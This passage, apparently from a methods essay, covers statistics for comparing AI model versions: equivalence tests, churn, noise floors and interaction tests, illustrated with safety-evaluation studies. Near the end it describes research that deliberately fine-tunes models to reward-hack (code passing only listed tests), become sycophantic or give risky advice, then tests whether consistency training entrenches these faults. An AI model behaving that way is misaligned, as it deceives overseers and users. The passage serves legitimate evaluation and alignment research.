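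The margin should reflect how much harm a change would do. If a service receives 100,000 dangerous requests a month, a fall of two percentage points in its refusal rate means 2,000 more harmful answers, and the company can decide whether it would accept that. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. This is sensible for translation, where a difference that raters cannot see may not matter much, but it is a poor argument in safety, where a change too small for raters to notice can still harm many people.

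Someone who has already seen the results can nearly always choose a margin wide enough to contain them. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, the researchers added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after inspecting their main outcomes. All five effects they tested fell inside it. The paper rightly labelled this result exploratory and noted that nobody had established that 7 points is negligible.

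### The two one-sided tests

The standard procedure is the two one-sided tests, or TOST, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* attributes to Schuirmann and Westlake. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the training lowered the average by *m* or more. The other tries to reject the hypothesis that it raised the average by *m* or more. For two versions of a model and pass-or-fail results, the steps are:

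1. Declare the margin *m* before running the evaluation.
2. Give both versions the same *n* prompts and count the losses *b* and the gains *c*.
3. Calculate the difference *d* = (*c* − *b*)/*n* and the disagreement rate *p_d* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*.
4. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, *d* ± 1.645·√(*p_d*/*n*).
5. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

A 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end, so checking whether the whole interval lies inside the margin is the same as running both one-sided tests at the 5% level. The true effect cannot lie beyond both edges of the margin at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%.

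In the example, the 90% interval is 0 ± 1.645 × 1.55, or about ±2.5 points. This supports claiming equivalence within 3 points but not within 2. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a stricter rule based on the 95% interval, which is ±3.04 points here, so the 3-point claim would narrowly fail.

The company was also lucky to get a result that supported the 3-point claim. If the training had fixed 33 prompts and spoiled 27, the 90% interval would have run from about −1.3 to +3.7 points, and the claim would have failed. Even when the true average effect is exactly zero, an evaluation of this size supports the claim only about one time in four.

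A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) is a set of reasoning puzzles in English and Korean, designed to be equally hard in both languages. With a margin of 10 points, 12 models passed the equivalence test, but McNemar's test found a difference of at most 4.8 points for four of them. To reduce publication bias, *Conditional equivalence testing* (2018) proposes testing for a difference first and for equivalence only if none is found. For those four models, researchers following that procedure would have found a difference without testing whether it was within the margin, so it is better to report both tests.

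Researchers can also leave the choice of margin to the reader by reporting the smallest margin at which both one-sided tests would reject. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because its experiment has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make trivially small effects statistically significant. In the example with 500 prompts, the smallest margin is 2.55 points. That is enough to rule out an effect that matters for a reader who would ignore a change of 3 points, but not for one who would worry about 2 points.

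### How many prompts an equivalence claim takes

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test:

n = ((z_α + z_β)·√p_d / m)²

Here z_α is 1.645, for tests at the 5% level, and z_β sets the power, the probability that a test rejects its hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Singh uses 0.84 for 80% power. With a disagreement rate of 0.12 and a margin of 2 points, this gives 1,855 prompts.

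That figure is too low for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. It gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of rejecting, but claiming equivalence requires both to reject, which happens only about 60% of the time when the true effect is zero. Raising that joint probability to 80% requires a z_β of 1.28 and about 2,570 prompts.

The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a 1-point margin takes four times as many prompts as a 2-point one. It also grows if the true effect isn't zero, because the effect is then closer to one edge of the margin and harder to distinguish from it. If the training improved the true average by one point, it would take about 7,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below two points.

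Prompt difficulty affects the number of items needed only through the disagreement rate. Compressing a model typically changed the result on 14% of items in MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but on only 4.8% of items in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. By Singh's formula, a 2-point margin therefore requires 2,164 items on MMLU and 749 on GPQA.

Adding prompts on which two models always agree narrows an interval measured in points, even though Kübler and colleagues show that such items add cost but no power to detect a difference. Suppose the company added 500 prompts so easy that both versions always pass. There would still be 60 changed results, now among 1,000 prompts, and the interval would shrink to about ±1.3 points. The model would pass at a 2-point margin, though the company had learned nothing more about the prompts on which behaviour can change. A declared margin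 therefore means little unless the developer has also fixed the set of prompts.

### An audit of equivalence claims

Singh devised these calculations for compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to make them cheaper to run. Companies often claim that the compressed models they release have lost almost no accuracy. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from published item-by-item results. Each comparison covers one benchmark or one subject within a benchmark.

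The two accuracies were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but results on individual items had changed in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model was tested on 198 questions about high-school geography. It lost 34 correct answers (17.17% of the items) and gained 34 others. McNemar's test correctly gives a p-value of 1, because the losses and gains are equal. But the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy is nearly ±7 points, so the identical scores are weak evidence that even the average was unaffected.

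Most of the comparisons showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points. This was true of 69% of the compressed versions that volunteers had made of models from 2023, and of 78% of more recent compressed versions from a single vendor. The vendor's models had changed less, but smaller differences take more data to detect.

Singh also examined claims from research papers, model documentation and vendors' websites that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None of the 16 eligible claims had a margin declared in advance. Ten were purely verbal, and six cited a measured result rather than a margin. No source released item-by-item results for the tasks in its claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and many may well be true. Of the 11 that gave enough information to assess, ten were based on enough items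 for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, though Singh had to estimate the disagreement rates from other models.

These numbers are for compression, which is meant to preserve a model's behaviour. Alignment training is meant to change it, so the disagreement rate, *p_d*, will probably be higher, and developers should measure it on their own models. In the first invented case, *p_d* was 0.20, which would raise the number of prompts required from 2,570 to about 4,280. Many alignment scores are ratings from a judge model rather than pass-or-fail results. For these, the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences can replace *p_d*, but Singh has not tested this extension.

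The logic of the test carries over to other model comparisons. Singh recommends the same reporting for any two models similar enough to be worth comparing: a margin, the paired test at that margin, the share of items that changed, the sample size used and the size required, and the item-by-item results.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval in the 500-prompt example allows for two kinds of chance: the company might have drawn other prompts, and the models might have given other answers. It does not allow for another grader or another training run. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the variance of an evaluation score into its sources. A simplified version for the difference between two models, with a term added for training runs, is

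variance ≈ V_prompts/n + V_answers/(nK) + V_graders/J + 2V_runs/R

for *n* prompts, *K* answers to each prompt from each version, *J* graders and *R* training runs of each version. Adding prompts shrinks only the first two terms.

The sample size *n* should count independent prompts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan tested whether models seek more resources or influence than a task needs, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree, which multiplied the variance by up to three, so Kaplan treats the sample size as 30, not 180. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for the same reason. By this standard, the usual eight-question test for emergent misalignment has a sample size of eight, however many answers researchers collect.

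Randomness in the answers is most obvious on short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports running nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed for sampling answers. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 5 to 15 points and was largest on tests with only 30 or 40 problems. Fraser and colleagues ran a safety benchmark five times on each model and found that scores usually varied more after fine-tuning. A developer who measures this noise only on the original model could therefore underestimate it for the fine-tuned one.

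Graders can add more uncertainty than prompts do. Messing analysed how three judge models rated the safety of 141 responses from four chatbots. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, error bars that ignored such sources of uncertainty were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

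Kaplan found that the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. This is compatible with Messing's finding, because Kaplan gave the same replies to the same grader twice, while Messing compared different graders. Comparing two versions of a model also removes some grader error, since a grader that is equally too strict with both doesn't change the difference between their scores. The error remains if the training changes something the grader reacts to, such as the length or tone of a refusal.

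Simple scoring rules can have the same fault. Singh scored one set of answers to mathematics problems with two standard rules and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%, mainly because the stricter rule rejected answers with a dollar sign. Under that rule, training that only taught the model to drop the dollar sign would look like a large improvement in mathematics.

### One checkpoint or the training method

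An interval over prompts describes one checkpoint, the set of weights that a single training run produced. A claim about the training method needs results from several runs, which developers of fine-tuned models rarely report. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed 300 such models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and found that only three of the models' descriptions gave results from more than one run.

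Differences between runs can exceed a margin of 2 or 3 points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three safety recipes, using two seeds for each. The seeds differed by up to 8.0 points in how often the model refused harmless requests, but by at most 2.3 points in how often it answered harmful requests unsafely. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports an 8-point difference in harmfulness between two runs of the same safety configuration, partly due to randomness in the answers. But Kaplan found that pairs of runs with different seeds agreed within their intervals. Developers therefore have to measure this noise for each recipe and each score.

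The Greek experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much the two kinds of interval can differ. With 1,000 test questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions is about ±3.4 points. The three runs with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If that spread is typical, comparing three runs with an intervention to three without it has a standard error of √(2 × 4.4²/3), or about 3.6 points, from variation between training runs alone. The 90% interval would be at least ±5.9 points even with unlimited prompts. Researchers would need about 37 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of showing that the method's average effect is within 3 points of zero.

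Several runs on one fixed test are not enough either. Wang points out that repeating the training does not measure the noise from choosing the questions, because the questions stay the same. The average over runs can also be a score that the recipe almost never produces. Choi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, 59 times to detect false answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five failed to reach the required score, and several of those did little better than guessing. The mean fell between the two groups, where there were hardly any runs. Developers should therefore report the score of every run.

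### When a null result counts as evidence

A null result that does not prove equivalence can still be evidence against a particular effect. Its strength as evidence depends on the power of the test. If the training has no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate gives a null result 95% of the time. If the training has the specified effect and the test has 80% power to detect it, the test gives a null result 20% of the time. A null result is therefore 4.75 times as likely with no effect as with the specified effect (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20). At 30% power, the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which is very little evidence.

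For McNemar's test, a close approximation to the power against a true effect δ is

power ≈ Φ(δ·√(n/p_d) − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Kübler and colleagues derive the same formula for a one-sided test, with 1.645 in place of 1.96. For the evaluation with 500 prompts, it gives these values:

| True effect | Power | How strongly a null result favours no effect |
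|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points | 30% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 3 points | 49% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 4.3 points | 80% | 4.75 to 1 |
| 5 points | 90% | about 9 to 1 |

The same null result is fairly good evidence against an effect of five points but almost no evidence against an effect of two. If no effect and an effect of 4.3 points seemed equally likely beforehand, the null result raises the probability of no effect to 83%. If the alternative is 2.2 points, the probability rises only to 58%. About five independent null results at 30% power provide as much evidence as one at 80%. These figures assume that the standard error includes every relevant source of noise. For a claim about a training method, leaving out the variation between training runs would overstate the power.

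Reporting only that a result was not significant also discards information. With 500 prompts, a measured difference of zero and a measured gain of 2.9 points would both be non-significant. But the difference of zero is about 6.5 times as likely if the training has no effect as if it has an effect of 3 points, while the gain of 2.9 points is nearly six times as likely if the true effect is a gain of 3 points as if there is none. Developers should publish the difference and its interval even when the test finds nothing.

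### The limits of a passed equivalence test

An equivalence result applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, three quarters of them with subtly harmful answers. A control copy was trained on correct answers to the same questions. With reasoning switched on, the 90% interval for the difference in self-interested behaviour lay within 3 points of zero, although it did not account for differences of up to about 3 points between server sessions. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the control.

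Even under fixed conditions, the test bounds only the change in the average score. If a model lost and gained results at the rates in Singh's geography example on 10,000 prompts, the 90% interval would be about ±1 point. The model would pass at a margin of 2 points even though more than 3,400 results had changed. It would also pass if one group of users had all the losses and another had all the gains.

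## Counting the individual answers that changed

The item-by-item results that go into McNemar's test also reveal gains and losses that cancel in the average. To count them, an evaluator sorts the prompts into a transition table. Suppose the company with 500 prompts scored 86% both times:

| | Passes with the training | Fails with the training |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without it** | 400 | 30 |
| **Fails without it** | 30 | 40 |

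The net change is the gains minus the losses, here zero. The churn is the share of prompts whose result changed in either direction, here 60 out of 500, or 12%. A report should give both numbers, because the same net change can come from very different amounts of churn.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted the answers that became right or wrong after a program rewrote a model's instructions to improve its scores. On 393 multiple-choice questions, the new instructions fixed 31 of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong, a net gain of eight from 54 changes. On 49 questions about legal evidence, they fixed eight answers and made nine wrong, so about a third of the results changed but the score fell by only one question. Mitra and Mahmud asked each question only once per set of instructions, so some of those answers might have changed even if the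 instructions had stayed the same.

### Subtracting the changes that chance produces

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often answers change when the model stays the same. Four small models answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. At temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% still received more than one label across five repeats, because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging. Labels varied most on borderline requests. For one model, 89% of the requests involving copyright received more than one label, but none of the 15 about self-harm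 did.

The simplest correction for chance is to repeat the test without changing anything. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then changed the labels on the answer options. It scored 39 both times, but five right answers had become wrong, five wrong answers had become right, and one wrong answer had turned into another. An exact repeat of the original questions changed four answers, so chance could explain about four of the 11 changes. Satla and Nagaraj chose this case afterwards as an illustration, and the correction mattered more for other models. In one group of ten model versions, relabelling changed 11.8 more answers per hundred than repetition did. In another group of 13, the difference was only 0.7 per hundred.

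The amount that chance alone would contribute to a measure is its noise floor. For pass-or-fail results, an evaluator can calculate the noise floor of churn by having each version answer every prompt twice. Let *p* be a prompt's pass rate without the intervention and *q* its pass rate with it. One answer from each version will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers from the same version will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves exactly (*q* − *p*)², the square of the effect on that prompt. Across all N prompts, on average,

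churn between versions − average churn within versions = (1/N) Σ τᵢ²

Because squares cannot be negative, gains and losses cannot cancel in this sum. The right-hand side is zero only if no pass rate changed, which is the sharp null. If each of the company's two versions changes its result on 8% of prompts when asked again, the excess churn is 12% − 8%, or 4%. Over 500 prompts, the squared effects add up to about 20. This could mean that 20 prompts switched between always failing and always passing, or that the pass rates of 80 prompts shifted by 50 percentage points.

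Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, offer a shortcut for multiple-choice tests that needs no repeated answers. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. If accuracy is *a* before training and *b* afterwards, they estimate the share of questions lost by chance as

(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

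The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. With four options and 80% accuracy both times, their product is 1.3%. But multiplying them assumes that the model is no more likely to get a question wrong afterwards if it guessed at that question before. If the model guesses at the same questions both times, chance losses are 5%, nearly four times as many. Collecting repeated answers to each question is therefore safer when the budget allows it.

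### How many answers each item needs

Excess churn can show that some pass rates changed, but finding out which ones takes many more answers. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied mathematics problems that other researchers had labelled as hard because a model solved them at most 10% of the time. They tested one checkpoint twice, with 32 answers per problem each time, and compared the two sets of hard problems. The overlap (the problems in both sets as a share of those in either) was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for models trained with different seeds. Resampling one unchanged model therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between training runs. With 8 to 16 answers per problem, the overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73, and Chakma and colleagues projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 answers.

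Many of these problems have pass rates close to 10%, so a few lucky answers move them across the threshold. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the change in each problem's pass rate with the noise in that change, instead of counting how many problems crossed a threshold.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have the same problem with patients who fill in a questionnaire before and after therapy. A patient's score may differ a little between two days even if nothing has changed. *Reliable change*, as *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, defines it, is change beyond what measurement error alone would produce. The usual measure is the Reliable Change Index (RCI), which Jacobson and Truax proposed in 1991. *suddengains*, a paper on software for analysing therapy data, sets out the formula, which in a version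 that allows the two measurements to have different errors is

RCI = (score after − score before)/S_diff, with S_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) and SE = *s*·√(1 − *r*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across people, and *r* is the reliability, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. A value above 1.96 counts as reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as reliable deterioration.

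*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to language models, with test questions in place of patients. Each model answered 2,000 questions ten times each. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, and the score for a question was the share of its ten answers that were correct. Cacioli compared two pairs of small models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

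For the Llama pair, the two standard errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so S_diff was √(0.058² + 0.062²), or 0.085. If Llama 3 answered a question correctly three times out of ten and Llama 3.1 did so five times, the RCI would be 0.2/0.085, or 2.35, and the question would count as reliably improved. A difference of one answer would give an RCI of 1.18, which is too low to count as reliable.

For this question, the cutoff is much too lenient. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the question's own 20 answers, is √(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10), or 0.21, so the improvement is less than one standard error. The index uses a single S_diff for all 2,000 questions. Most of them are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong, so they have almost no noise and make S_diff too small for the questions in between. If a question had a 50% pass rate in both versions, the two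 versions' scores would still differ by two or more answers about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise varies between questions, but reports that using a separate S_diff for each level of difficulty increased the number of reliable changes. That may be true of the total, since separate values make the cutoff stricter for middling questions and looser for the others.

### Two small gains and the changes behind them

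Cacioli found changes in both directions behind both gains:

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain in accuracy | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| All 2,000 questions: improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| All 2,000 questions: deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions excluded at floor or ceiling | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Analysable questions: improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Analysable questions: deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

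The excluded questions are those that both versions always got wrong or both always got right. Leaving them out makes the churn look larger, partly because the rule selects for change. A question that Llama 3 never answered correctly stays in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 answered it correctly at least once, so every such question that remains has improved by at least one answer. Shares calculated over all 2,000 questions do not have this bias.

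The figures for Llama are also inconsistent. The shares of analysable questions imply 591 changed answers, but the shares of the whole test imply 426. The answers to the excluded questions did not change, so the two counts should be equal, as they are for Qwen (560 both ways). Llama's churn over the whole test is therefore either 21% or 30%.

Some of the measured churn is regression toward the mean. If a model with a true pass rate of 30% on a question answers it correctly in only one of ten attempts, it will probably score higher on the next ten, even if the model hasn't changed. Questions near the floor also have more room to rise than to fall. Among the analysable questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Among those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli argues that regression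 cannot explain all of the churn, because different subjects got worse in the two pairs.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the changes again. For Qwen, the 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, 299, but the 254 deteriorations did not. The shuffling seems to test the direction of the changes and not whether they were real, so this result probably doesn't show that the deteriorations were noise. Swapping the labels on a question turns an improvement into a deterioration of the same size, so the same 560 questions still count as changed. The number of heads in 560 coin tosses has a 95th percentile of about 299, which matches the published figure. Improvements and deteriorations cannot both exceed a threshold set this way, because it is more than half the number of changed questions. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations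 both exceeded their threshold of 229, apparently because the threshold was based on 426 changed questions and the results on 591. To test for noise, an evaluator could pool the 20 answers to each question and split them at random into two sets of ten, which would remove any real difference between the versions.

The size of the changes is better evidence that many were real. Among the questions counted as reliably changed, the median change was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine out of ten for Qwen. A question with an unchanged 50% pass rate would move by five or more answers only about 4% of the time. Both gains are therefore the net result of large changes in both directions, although the exact number of large changes is uncertain.

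Asking each question once would have missed many of these changes. Cacioli compared the index for the Llama pair with single answers at temperature zero. Of the 425 reliably changed questions, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single answers. For instance, if a question's pass rate falls from 95% to 60%, the most likely answer may still be the correct one. Conversely, 83 of the 329 questions whose single answers changed (25%) showed no reliable change on the index. The 42% may be too high, since the lenient cutoff probably put some unchanged questions among the 425.

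### Cancellation with a measured noise floor

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found changes that cancelled out almost perfectly. They placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each test question, and collected 20 answers per question with this text and 20 without it. To estimate the noise directly, they simulated 1,000 experiments in which both sets of answers came from the model's answers without the text, so any difference was due to chance.

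On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, the meaningless text changed GPT-4.1's average accuracy by 0.0 points, but accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 6.5 points. The noise floor was 2.2 points, so chance does not explain the other 4.3. Zhang and colleagues also split the answers at random into two halves and measured the changes separately in each. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.77, whereas pure noise would have given a correlation near zero.

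Splitting the answers also corrects for regression to the mean. GPT-4.1's score fell by an average of 30.7 points on the tenth of questions where it seemed to lose most, but some of those questions were in the worst tenth only by chance. When Zhang and colleagues picked the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the loss in the other half, the loss was 23.5 points. Their experiment changed the prompts rather than the model, but developers can use the same method to compare a model before and after training.

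### Attributing the changes to the intervention

If the changes exceed the noise floor by more than chance can explain, the sharp null is false for that checkpoint. An evaluator can conclude this without knowing which questions changed. If the evaluator counts the questions that pass a significance test, they have to compare that count with the number noise would produce, because at the 5% level about 100 of 2,000 questions would pass even if nothing had changed.

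Refuting the sharp null does not show that the intended feature of the training caused the changes. Any further training may produce churn, and so may a different random seed. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, varying only the seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, all five runs scored about 85%, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. A developer who found 5% churn after safety training could not tell from that number whether the safety content had caused any of it.

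The remedy is a placebo-like control, a run with equal but irrelevant training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used one to study midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. Some of their models trained on documents describing the motives they were meant to adopt, while the control trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated documents. All the models then went through the same later stages. Each comparison a developer can make includes different sources of churn:

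| Comparison | What can change the answers |
|---|---|
| One model asked twice | Random choice of words, inconsistent grading |
| Two control runs with different seeds | The above, and chance in training |
| The original model and a control run | The above, and further training in general |
| A control run and a run with the intervention | Random choice of words, inconsistent grading, chance in training, and the content of the intervention |

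The developer can isolate the effect of the intervention's content by applying the earlier subtraction to whole training runs. This requires at least two runs with the intervention and two control runs, all with different seeds, and one answer per prompt from each run. Suppose that a run with the intervention and a control run differ on 13% of prompts on average, while two runs of the same kind differ on 11%. The excess of two points estimates the average squared effect of the content on a prompt's pass rate, where the pass rate is now an average over possible training runs. The estimate is rough with only two runs of each kind, because chance in a single run can shift many prompts at once. If the excess stays close to zero as the developer adds runs, the changed answers came from chance and from further training in general, and the content of the intervention had little effect on the answers.

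## Finding groups that respond in opposite directions

Excess churn shows that training changed some answers, but not whether the gains were on one kind of prompt and the losses on another. In the first invented case, every gain was on a dangerous request and every loss was on a harmless question. An effect that differs in size or sign between prompts, languages, models or training runs is called heterogeneous. To look for one, an evaluator divides the prompts or models into groups, estimates the average effect in each, and tests whether those effects differ by more than chance would produce.

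### Choosing the groups

The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any results, since someone who knows which prompts improved can define a group to contain them. The purpose of the training usually suggests which groups to use. Training a model to refuse could worsen its responses to harmless requests, so dangerous and harmless requests belong in separate groups. Training on safety data written mostly in English may have different effects in other languages, and training on data about weapons may have different effects on questions about medicine. If the developer applied the same training to several base models, each base model is also a group.

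Evaluators should define groups only by things that the training cannot change. If an evaluator grouped prompts by whether the trained model refused them, the training would have helped determine which prompts were in each group. Grouping prompts by the original model's score is also risky, because of regression toward the mean.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, grouped results by type of failure. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They labelled each failed attempt with its cause, and fixed the labels before looking at how the same task went with any other remedy. They also committed in advance to a remedy for each type of failure, so they could not choose the pairings to fit the results. They predicted that a better harness would help most where the agent had made an error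 in carrying out a step. The harness is the software around the model, which sets the answer format and can report errors back. It beat the average of the other remedies by 9.6 points, with an interval from 4.8 to 13.9. They predicted that a skill, a set of written instructions, would help most where the agent had followed the wrong procedure. Its advantage was 3.8 points, with an interval from −5.7 to 14.5, so the data did not support that prediction.

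Their results also show that a skill's effect can depend on the base model. A skill they had optimised for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, cut GPT-5.6-sol's score on one set of questions from 62.0% to 13.6%, because it led the model to fill the answer field with notes. With the same harness, the same skill raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 66.2% to 68.2%.

### Differences in size and differences in sign

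Suppose that the estimated effects in two groups are D₁ and D₂, with standard errors s₁ and s₂. An interaction test asks whether the two true effects differ:

z = (D₁ − D₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A common mistake is to skip this step and conclude that the groups differ because one has a significant effect and the other does not. If both groups have a standard error of two points, a gain of five points is significant and a gain of three is not, but the two-point difference between them is far from significant.

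With more than two groups, the usual test adds up the squared distances from the average effect D̄, in which groups with smaller standard errors count for more:

Q = Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)²/sᵢ²

For four groups, Q is significant at the 5% level above 7.81.

Statisticians call an interaction quantitative if the effects have the same sign but different sizes, and qualitative if some groups gain and others lose. Only a qualitative interaction can make real effects on different groups cancel in the average. Jin and colleagues found a clear quantitative interaction on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. One skill raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 66.2 points with a minimal harness and by 2.2 points with a richer one that already enforced short answers. On another set of questions, a skill lowered the score by 22.8 points with the minimal harness and raised it by 1.7 with the richer one. These two effects differ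 by 24.4 points (95% interval 19.1 to 29.8), so the skill's effect depends on the harness. But that interval doesn't show that the skill helps with the richer harness, because the difference would still be 22.8 points if the skill had no effect there.

Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon, two biostatisticians, published a test for qualitative interactions in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have true effects of opposite signs. The steps are:

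1. Divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up these squares for the groups that gained, and separately for the groups that lost.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums.
4. Conclude that the signs differ if this sum exceeds a critical value. At the 5% level the value is 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three, 5.43 for four and 10.99 for ten.

The smaller sum is large only if there is good evidence of both positive and negative effects. With two groups, the test amounts to checking whether one effect is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other is more than 1.645 standard errors below.

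Both tests need much more data than a test of the overall average. In the example with 500 prompts, the standard error of the average effect was 1.55 points. If half of those prompts were dangerous and half harmless, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be 3.1 points. The interaction test would then have an 80% chance of detecting true effects of about +4.3 and −4.3 points. The Gail and Simon test would need effects of about +6.3 and −6.3 points for the same chance. Failing to find opposite signs in a small evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the groups respond in the same direction.

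### A skill whose gains and losses cancelled

Jin and colleagues report one case in which opposite effects cancelled almost perfectly. The test was 124 multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics from LiveMathematicianBench. A program had written the skill by studying Qwen3.5-9B's successes and failures on training questions, and the researchers then gave it unchanged to Sonnet 5. On the 53 questions with a recurring answer option that was correct, the score rose by 6.60 points. On the other 71 it fell by 4.93 points. The average effect is

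(53 × 6.60 − 71 × 4.93)/124 = −0.002 points

A shortcut probably explains this. Jin and colleagues found that such skills can pick up quirks of a dataset, and this one may have led the model to favour the recurring option whether or not it was right.

This example tested a written skill for an agent, not alignment training, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show how often alignment training behaves this way. The groups were probably also chosen after seeing the results, since they depend on a peculiarity of these questions that few people would think of in advance. The two figures also lack confidence intervals. If the effect on single questions has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard errors for the two groups are 4.1 and 3.6 points. The 11.5-point difference between the groups is then 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is significant. In the Gail and Simon test,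 however, the smaller sum is (4.93/3.56)², or 1.9, which is below the threshold of 2.71. On that assumption, the data would show that the skill affects the two kinds of question differently, but not that it helps one and harms the other.

The cancellation was also specific to one model. With the simplest harness, the same skill raised GPT-5.6-sol's average on these questions from 52.2% to 61.6%.

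### Consistency training and four kinds of fault

The closest example from alignment research concerns consistency training, which trains a model to give similar outputs to related inputs or on repeated attempts. It is popular because it needs few or no human-written answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether it also changes how well a model behaves. They took seven open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned copies of them to have one of four faults, which gave 108 faulty models:

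- Reward hacking is exploiting the way a task is scored, for example by writing code that only passes the listed tests.
- Emergent misalignment was induced here with risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on a misleading cue, in this case rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy is agreeing with the user, here about a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

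Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency training methods and measured the change in each fault. In five of them, the model generates new training answers. The other two, BCT and ACT, train the model to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue as it would if the cue were absent. The table gives the mean change in misaligned behaviour, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters, so negative numbers are improvements. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

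| What the model learns from | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer it finds most probable (Self-Confidence) | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 | +0.9 |
| The best of three differently generated answers (Diverse-Decoding) | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 | −8.3 |
| Answers that agree across formats (Multi-View) | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 | +0.8 |
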